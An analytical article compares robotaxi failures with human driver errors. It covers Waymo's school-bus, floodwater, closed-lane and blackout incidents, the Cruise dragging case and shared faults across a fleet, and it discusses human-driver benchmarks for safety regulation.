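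It is harder to establish whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped buses more often than people do. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, claimed in December 2025 that the November updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers". His statement, reported in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), gives no rate for either Waymo or human drivers. The natural measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that exposure figure in its December letter, and also asked what role remote workers played in deciding whether a car could proceed.

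Outsiders have tried to check the claim with the Austin camera records. Koopman divided 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12 per 100 vehicles, and estimated the human figure at around 1 per 100. Koopman's later essay, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, put Waymo's record at "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers'. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that one in four Waymos had illegally passed a bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a ratio of about 65. If the number of violations was roughly the same, one in four implies a fleet of about 100 cars, half the size Koopman assumed.

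Both comparisons are per vehicle rather than per mile, which makes robotaxis look worse because they drive more than ordinary cars. The national fleet drives about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. With 3,067 cars, that is about 34,000 miles a year per car, roughly three times the mileage of a typical American car. If Austin's robotaxis drive as much as the rest of the fleet, adjusting for mileage would reduce Koopman's ratio to 3 or 4 and the larger ratio to about 20.

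In a national comparison, however, the cars look 13 times better than people. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 42 million illegal passings is about 13 per million miles. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 Waymo incidents by late November 2025. The whole fleet would have driven about 26 million miles in the first 13 weeks of the school year, so that is about one incident per million miles.

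The national comparison is much weaker than the Austin comparisons. Its human figure estimates every illegal passing in the country, while its Waymo figure includes only incidents that two school districts found. Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the incidents there. The district discovered them when it reviewed camera footage after the Atlanta case, according to an assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The Austin comparisons use the same cameras to catch people and robotaxis. They suggest that Waymo was worse than local drivers up to January 2026, though the margin is uncertain. They cannot test Waymo's claim about its later software, and no independent count of encounters has tested it either.

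Koopman also argues that people learn from being caught. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations, and about 98 per cent of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. That figure is weak evidence of learning. If the cameras catch only one vehicle in 263, more than 99 per cent of all drivers will avoid a ticket over a similar period, whether or not they have learned anything. The 2 per cent repeat rate is higher than the general rate, as one would expect if some people are habitually careless or regularly drive along a bus route. The tickets may still work, but showing that would require comparing ticketed drivers with similar drivers whom no camera had caught.

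### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars tended to slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

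The system detected the water but responded too weakly, so the failure was not one of perception. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. The problem may have appeared on faster roads because stopping there also risks a collision from behind, but that is a guess.

People make what looks like much the same mistake when they drive into floodwater, and many die. The US National Weather Service attributes more than half of the country's flood-related drownings to vehicles driven into dangerous water. Drivers often see the water, slow down and go on because they misjudge its depth or want to get home. Nobody knows how often they do this per mile or per flooded road they meet, and the number of deaths doesn't measure it because most people who drive through a flooded road get across. So the evidence doesn't show whether Waymo's cars enter floodwater more or less often than people do.

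As an interim remedy, Waymo reduced the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This does not make the cars better at judging water. A company can restrict its fleet this way within a day, but a city cannot keep all its human drivers at home. When it filed the report in May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

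### Closed lanes and unfamiliar scenes

One Waymo on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered pre-planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed freeway lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

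A car that does not recognise a row of cones as a closure has misread the scene, while one that recognises the closure but crosses it to avoid something else has applied the wrong priority, much as the cars did around school buses. Waymo's new software for the 3,871 affected vehicles addressed both faults and also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

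The last change matters because the cars had entered some of these zones at speed. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May when his Waymo sped up as it approached a confusing merge with construction signs and police lights ahead. Police chased the car through the zone.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later, but its cars were involved in more closed-lane incidents that autumn. AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast website that summarised the next filing, recall 26E086, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, dates the filing to 19 November and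 says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By then Waymo had halted all freeway driving, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, and had not finished a remedy. The earlier repair may have failed, or the autumn incidents may have had a different cause.

People also enter work zones by mistake, usually because they are drunk, distracted or confused by the markings. Crashes in American work zones kill around 900 people a year, but that total includes crashes in lanes open to traffic and omits drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything, so it can't be used to calculate a human rate to compare with Waymo's thirteen entries in April and May. On the evidence available, people and the software both enter closed lanes, but for different reasons. It is harder to find a sober person who keeps driving at speed, because an attentive driver who is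 unsure what the cones mean will normally slow down.

California also cited an incident involving another unfamiliar scene, a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, police cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from an accident or debris ahead. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a Waymo tried to get around a highway patrol car during one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan writes that he had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it and was puzzled, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

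His story is only one driver's memory, and some impatient people surely try to pass, but it illustrates how people can infer what others want. Hogan didn't need to recognise a rolling roadblock, because he knew that police who weave across a road with their lights on probably want others to stay back. An automated system can track every vehicle accurately and still fail here, because safe behaviour depends on what the police are trying to achieve.

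Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier Waymo recall over software that inaccurately predicted how a towed vehicle would move, and another over how the software responded to poles and similar fixed objects. Human drivers also hit poles, usually after losing control or looking away, but few who are watching a towed vehicle would expect it to steer itself.

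### An officer hidden from view

The other recall of November 2026, 26E087, concerns a crash at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies gives the fullest public account, and the shorter Reuters report agrees on the essentials. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

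The car had recognised the officer's signal well enough to obey it, so the failure came later, when he went out of sight. Two faults could explain this. The software might have stopped representing the officer once the sensors lost him, or it might have kept an estimate of his position but treated his instruction as expired. A better tracker would fix only the first fault, because the car also needed to retain the order to wait.

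A driver whom an officer has just told to stop does not normally assume the order is cancelled when a lorry passes between them, because the driver knows the officer is still there. Drivers do misread hand signals, and impatient ones edge forward when they think an officer has forgotten them. Of all the Waymo recalls, this one comes closest to an error that an attentive person would not make, but the evidence is a single reported collision, and no one has measured how often people make the same mistake.

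Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November, six months after the crash. According to AutoSpies, the filing came late partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Cruise and the seconds after a crash

A driverless car can also do the wrong thing after a collision it did little to cause. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

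Cruise said in its recall report to NHTSA that the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was meant to move the car out of traffic after some collisions. That is sensible after a scraped door, because a stationary car in a live lane may cause another crash, but it was disastrous with a person trapped under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

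Human drivers also drag people, sometimes because they are fleeing and sometimes because they do not know that anyone is there. The driver who first hit this pedestrian left the scene. Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired to study the crash, concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without finding out more. The car's second movement failed that standard in a different way from a driver who flees. The car had already stopped, and it moved again to carry out a safety manoeuvre based on a wrong description of the crash.

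The initial impact and the dragging should be judged separately rather than as a single crash. Many good drivers might well have hit the pedestrian too, since she landed in front of the Cruise car with almost no warning, but most of them would not have dragged her.

### Which of these errors differ from human ones

Set against the same two questions, the cases divide as follows.

| What the car did | Mechanism | Do people do it? | Difference |
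|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for a school bus, then passed it | The rule against blocking buses overrode the rule to wait | Yes, very often | Cause |
| Passed a school bus on a remote worker's advice | A person gave the wrong answer | Yes | None |
| Drove into floodwater | Detected the water but only slowed | Yes; rate unknown | None apparent |
| Entered closed freeway lanes | Missed the closure, or gave another hazard priority | Yes; rate unknown | Cause, though the speed is unusual |
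| Tried to pass a rolling roadblock | Unfamiliar scene | Probably seldom | Probably kind |
| Moved off when an officer was hidden | Instruction lost with its source | Hardly ever, if attentive | Kind |
| Dragged a pedestrian after stopping | Wrong classification of the crash | Hardly ever, if attentive | Kind |

Whether people make the same error as a driverless car depends on how narrowly the error is described. Waymo's error is one of the most common on American roads if it is described broadly, as illegally passing a school bus. But probably no human driver has ever driven on because software classified the car as obstructing the bus, which is the narrow description. The broad description is the right one for estimating the danger to a child, who is at the same risk whatever made the car move. Engineers need the narrow one, because fines and cameras may deter an impatient driver but do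 not correct a faulty prediction.

How foreign an error is to people is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. The rolling roadblock led to no reported collision, the case of the hidden officer led to one, and the Cruise dragging left a woman severely injured. The software's mistake looks most like a person's when it involves floodwater, which drowns American drivers every year.

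## Faults shared by every vehicle in a fleet

A shared fault is a defect present in every copy of a system. It makes the copies fail in the same circumstances, often at the same time. When the August 2025 software release caused a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus, every car running that release had the same defect. An impatient human driver who passes a stopped school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do it.

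Human drivers mostly fail independently. An ice storm can cause many crashes at once, but drivers differ in caution, experience and eyesight, so they do not all make the same mistake. Vehicles in a fleet can all make the same mistake because they run copies of one program, and they may also depend on a single map, mobile network or team of remote workers.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a fleet has *n* vehicles and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is *np*, whether or not the failures are connected. The connection affects the variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average:

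variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Each vehicle adds p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the other n − 1 vehicles. The number of these correlation terms grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so even a small correlation can add substantially to the variance in a large fleet.

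In a fleet of 4,000 vehicles, roughly the size of Waymo's in 2026, a daily failure chance of 0.001 per vehicle gives an average of 4 failures a day. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2, and almost every day has fewer than ten failures. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 41 and the standard deviation rises to about 13.

The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 13 around an average of 4 means many days with few failures and a small number of days with very many. For example, a shared fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and stops about a tenth of the fleet would produce exactly this correlation.

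| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average failures on an ordinary day | 4 | 3.6 |
| Average failures on the one bad day in 1,000 | 4 | 404 |
| Average over all days | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 12.8 |

The two fleets have the same failure rate, but only the one with the shared fault will ever leave 400 cars standing in the road at once. A year's records would probably not distinguish the fleets, because there is a 69 per cent chance that no such failure occurs in a given year. After a year without one, the fleet with the shared fault would look slightly safer than the other.

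Correlation also weakens the evidence from a large fleet's record. At ρ = 0.01, a day's driving by 4,000 cars gives about as much information about the average failure rate as a day's driving by 98 independent cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

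Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But they sometimes also sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo adopted these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

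About 70 remote workers serve Waymo's global fleet at any one time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. In a hypothetical case where each request takes a minute and 100 arrive every minute, the team could answer only 70, so the queue would grow by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait more than four minutes. A short delay for one car can therefore become a blocked junction when hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

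Stalled cars can also make the queue harder to clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker might have to free one car before another could move. He suggests this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He also argues that a car may belong at Level 3 of SAE's scale rather than Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane until help comes, where a human driver would not.

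Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. It cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. City officials said people had to move more than 60 cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). On the same day, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well, because the failure depended on how many cars needed help at the same time.

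At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces a text that the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine. City staff struggled to reach the company. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. The surge that held up the cars also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

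The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which both license robotaxis, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting standards for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to reveal how many cars had stalled at a CPUC conference in January, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, but told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's current rule-making needed to address.

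That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, even if the cars caused no collision. But Waymo had made changes by then. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A Waymo director said at a city hearing in March that the cars would not need to contact remote workers at all in such an outage.

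These changes depend on the company being able to reach its cars. CBS News reports that mobile service also failed that night and cut the cars off from their base, whereas Waymo describes only an overload. If the network did fail, a message about the blackout might not have reached the cars either. Phil Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could knock out power, roads and communications at once.

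### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000. Police reported no injuries, but local media said that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

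The police blamed a "system failure" without explaining it. According to iFeng's Chinese technology column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. The column also reports several rear-end collisions. In *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, the Korean journalist 김 (2026) mentions collisions too, and emergency-call functions that did not work in some cars.

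If the column is right, Baidu's cars had lost their link altogether, whereas Waymo's remote workers in San Francisco had received too many requests. In both cities, the cars stopped because that is usually the safe response when a single car can't proceed normally. On an elevated road, stopping may be dangerous even for one car, and a hundred stopped cars can close a city's main roads.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service from 1 April, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July, according to iFeng. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote help with its on-board system. That requirement addresses the dependence on a shared link more directly than adding remote workers would. China had resumed authorising robotaxis by late July, after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise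 de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July, when Waymos idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The December repair didn't help because it dealt with unanswered queries from the cars, not flat batteries. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

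### Past miles and new software

A person who has driven safely for twenty years will probably drive much the same way tomorrow, but a fleet may be running different software by then. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that every software update, change of equipment or expansion into a new area can make past data a less reliable guide to future safety.

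Suppose one version of a program drives 100 million miles without a fatal crash. By a standard statistical rule, if no fatal crash occurs in *M* independent miles, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*M*, or 3 per 100 million miles here. Then the company installs a new version. At 2 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's national mileage in late 2025, the new version would drive 8 million miles in four weeks. Even with no fatal crashes, those miles alone would show only that its rate was below about 38 per 100 million. Reaching 100 million miles would take 50 weeks, so a company that updated its software more than once a year would replace each version before it had driven that far.

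Restarting the mileage count from zero after an update is too strict, because most of the program usually stays the same and developers can rerun old situations in simulation. An update may also make the cars safer, in which case the old miles understate their safety. But how much the old miles should count depends on what the update changed, which can't be determined from mileage. The school-bus release, for example, disrupted a rule about waiting that had worked before.

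### When fast repair makes up for a shared fault

Because every vehicle in a fleet has the same fault, one correction can remove it from all of them. Waymo announced its changes for power cuts three days after the blackout. Nobody can correct every human driver at once, and each year's new drivers have to learn the same lessons again. A fair comparison has to account for this difference, because a system that makes an error more often than people do this month may never make it again after a correction.

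Suppose a new fault makes a fleet commit some error ten times as often as people would over the same miles, and engineers remove it completely after 30 days. By then the fleet has made as many of these errors as people would make in 300 days, so its total is lower than theirs only from day 301. If the repair takes six months, as Waymo's did for the hidden police officer, that point comes about five years after the fault appears. It never comes if the repair fails or new faults of the same size keep appearing quickly enough. Sending software to the cars may take days, but finding the cause and proving that the correction works can take much longer.

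The calculation also assumes that a hundred errors do the same harm whether they happen together or months apart. This is roughly true when cars pass school buses, because engineers can learn from the first few incidents before many more occur. But in a blackout, fire crews and tow trucks can deal with one blocked junction far more easily than with a hundred at once. Most of the damage from a sudden stoppage happens before anyone can write a fix, so fixing the fault quickly helps only with the next stoppage.

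Withdrawing the cars is quicker than repairing them. On 17 November 2026 California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's nationwide halt to freeway driving affected five of its 13 areas. A withdrawal works even before anyone understands the fault, but it removes the service everywhere at once, which would matter more in a city that relied on it.

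A company can also limit the number of cars a fault affects by installing new software on a few cars first. If a new version causes one dangerous error per 1,000 car-days, 40 cars would make about three such errors in 75 days, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The full fleet of 4,000 would make about 300 in the same time. Staged release therefore catches fairly common faults with far less harm, provided that somebody is watching for the right errors.

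It is much weaker against faults that need rare conditions or large numbers. Forty cars might never meet a city-wide blackout, and if they did, they could not overwhelm 70 remote workers. An operator can test for such failures by simulating a surge of requests or a lost network, and can monitor queue length as well as each car's behaviour. Regulators can also stage the fleet's growth. Two months before the blackout, SFCTA (2025) proposed permits that would expand step by step according to performance. A fleet that grew this way could still outgrow its remote staff, but the shortage would be more likely to show while few cars were stranded.

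## Which human driver is the benchmark?

A city that lets a robotaxi fleet grow in stages has to decide what standard the cars must meet before each expansion. Most proposals compare the cars with a human driver, and the result can depend on which driver is chosen. A collision in California in January 2026 is a good test case because Waymo and its critics have compared the car with different human drivers.

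### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 am on 23 January, a Waymo was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video. The car turned left at a stop sign and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

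The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been breaking the lower limit moments before, but the car could have sped up after leaving the zone. It may have needed half of the 12 metres to react and brake. To go from 15 to 17 mph in the other 6 metres, it would have had to accelerate at about 1 metre per second squared, which is ordinary for a car that has just turned a corner. The car's speed log would show whether it broke the limit in the school zone.

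NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the agency wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The NTSB account, released in March, is preliminary and gives neither a probable cause nor the speed at impact. In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times mentioned the NHTSA investigation but no findings.

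### The average driver

The average driver's crash rate is the number of crashes in an area divided by all the miles people drove there, drunk or sober. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that a machine that matched this rate would crash more often per mile than sober drivers but less often than drunk ones.

Goodall estimated how much lower the crash rate would be if everybody drove well. He used an American study that recorded what more than 3,500 drivers did in their own cars over three years, whether or not they crashed. "Model" driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, made up 18.7 per cent of the driving but only 12.3 per cent of the crashes. Its crash rate was 13.5 per million miles, about a third lower than the overall rate of 20.2. Both rates are high because the study counted bumps too slight to cause damage.

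Attention accounts for nearly all of that difference. Attentive driving had a crash rate 33 per cent below the average, while the rate for sober driving was only 0.5 per cent below it. Sobriety would matter much more in a benchmark based on deaths, because alcohol plays a larger part in fatal crashes than in minor ones. People with a child in the back seat crashed at half the rate of model drivers, though when and where parents drive may explain this as much as how they drive.

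The average human driver is a useful benchmark for judging a fleet over millions of miles, but it is little help in judging one collision, because individual drivers would have acted very differently. Some would have passed the school at 25 mph while looking at a phone, and others would have crept past. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher Riggs argues that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones while many people do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. He is probably right, but being safer than drivers who speed past schools is a low standard.

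### The attentive driver

Waymo's version of the attentive driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The simulated driver is already looking towards the danger when it develops.

The model's reaction time varies with the situation. Its designers at Waymo assumed that people react when events depart from what they expected, and that they take longer when the evidence builds up slowly. A driver would take longer to react to a car drifting towards the next lane than to a child running out from behind an SUV, because the drift gives only weak evidence at first. Analysts mark when the first surprising sign appears and when the need to act has become clear. The model predicts the response time from the interval between the two, using a relationship that the designers fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. The simulated driver then brakes or swerves.

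In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022), Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either a model of an attentive human driver or the company's software. The attentive driver model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. The software avoided 75 per cent and cut the risk by 93 per cent.

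How much safer the software looks depends on which driver it is compared with. The original drivers crashed in every case and the software in 25 per cent, so compared with them it appears to remove three quarters of the crashes. The attentive driver crashed in 37.5 per cent, so compared with that driver the software removes only a third. The sample also favours both the software and the attentive driver over the original drivers, because it contains only situations in which people had failed. For the same reason, the sample cannot be used to find situations that people handle easily and the software does not, such as those of the four newly injured people in the invented example of 1,000.

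Waymo applied the same model to the Santa Monica collision. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the company said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It said a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called this a demonstration of the "material safety benefit" of its system, according to *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

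The gap between those speeds matters because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. If the car and the person both brake at 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3. The person would therefore have started braking about 2.3 metres later, which is only 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

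Waymo's claim is plausible, but outsiders need the inputs to its simulation to check it. The claim also doesn't address whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Waymo compared its car with a human "in this same situation", which presumably means a driver already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared.

### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

An earlier United Nations vehicle rule, Regulation 157, includes a numerical model of a human driver. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways while letting the person behind the wheel attend to something else. It requires that these systems not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and the driver model helps define "preventable".

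When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk after noticing that the car is leaving its lane, and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the system should too.

These delays suit a motorway cut-in but make no sense outside a school, where almost any machine could beat the model driver. At 17 mph a car covers 8.7 metres in 1.15 seconds, so the model driver would hit a child who appeared 6 metres ahead before braking.

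*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that Regulation 157 also defines "unreasonable risk" by a human standard, as a risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The regulation does not define "risk" or "safety" on their own. It accepts that some collisions will remain, and according to its guidance, a machine can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not.

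### The careful and competent driver

British criminal law already holds people to the standard of a competent and careful driver. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. The courts have worked out what this means case by case.

RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission to the British government from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, defines "careful" and "competent" separately. Careful drivers give driving their full attention, are not impaired and follow the rules. Competent drivers have the knowledge, skill and experience to anticipate what others will do, spot hazards early and adjust to the conditions. By these definitions, Waymo's attentive driver is careful throughout the simulation but has little chance to be competent,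 because most of the anticipating has to happen before the emergency begins.

Phil Koopman's answer to Waymo depends on that difference. As Changing Lanes summarises it, a careful and competent driver who saw the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children would have slowed down before anyone ran out. If the Waymo did not slow down, the collision was a predictable result of too little caution, however quickly the car braked.

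Changing Lanes calls this the professional standard, but the two standards differ slightly. The law requires careful and competent driving from everyone, including a teenager who has just passed the test, while the professional standard applies to people who carry passengers or goods for a living. A robotaxi does commercial work, which is a good reason to hold it to the professional standard. But professionals also tire and make mistakes, so their actual crash rate does not measure ideal driving.

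The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment for motorway lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by the British government's Department for Transport. The assessment defines such a driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor can find and watch such people, though good examiners may still disagree about how fast to drive past a school.

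### What a slower approach is worth

An invented calculation shows how Waymo and Koopman can both be right. Suppose that a child appears 6 metres in front of a car and stays in its path, and that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the driver reacts. If the car approaches at speed *v* and the driver reacts after *t* seconds, the car travels *vt* before braking. The speed at impact is then

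√[v² − 2a(d − vt)]

where *a* is the braking rate and *d* is the distance at which the child appears. If the quantity in square brackets is negative, the car stops in time.

| Approach speed | Reaction time | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 17 mph | 0.3 s | Hits the child at 5.3 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 s | Hits the child at 15.5 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.3 s | Stops 0.8 m short |
| 15 mph | 0.7 s | Hits the child at 11.6 mph |
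| 10 mph | 0.7 s | Stops 1.4 m short |

At 17 mph the quicker reaction makes a very large difference, as Waymo claims. But a driver who reacts more slowly and approaches at 10 mph does not hit the child at all. The machine therefore looks much better than a person if you compare only the first two rows, but worse if you compare the first row with the last.

The third row is the most useful to an engineer. A car can both react quickly and drive cautiously, so one with the quick reaction needs to slow by only 2 mph to avoid the child. These figures don't show what would have happened in Santa Monica, where the distance, the braking and the girl's movements were different. Since she had almost crossed, a slower car might also have missed her by arriving later.

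### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent human driver as a benchmark. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In applying the test, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which the government must frame with two aims: that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they will make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could achieve only the first aim if cheap robotaxis added enough traffic.

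The wording followed a long argument. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, had put three possible standards to consultation:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who replied to the consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. So in their joint report of January 2022, the Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers and recommended that the law require them to publish it.

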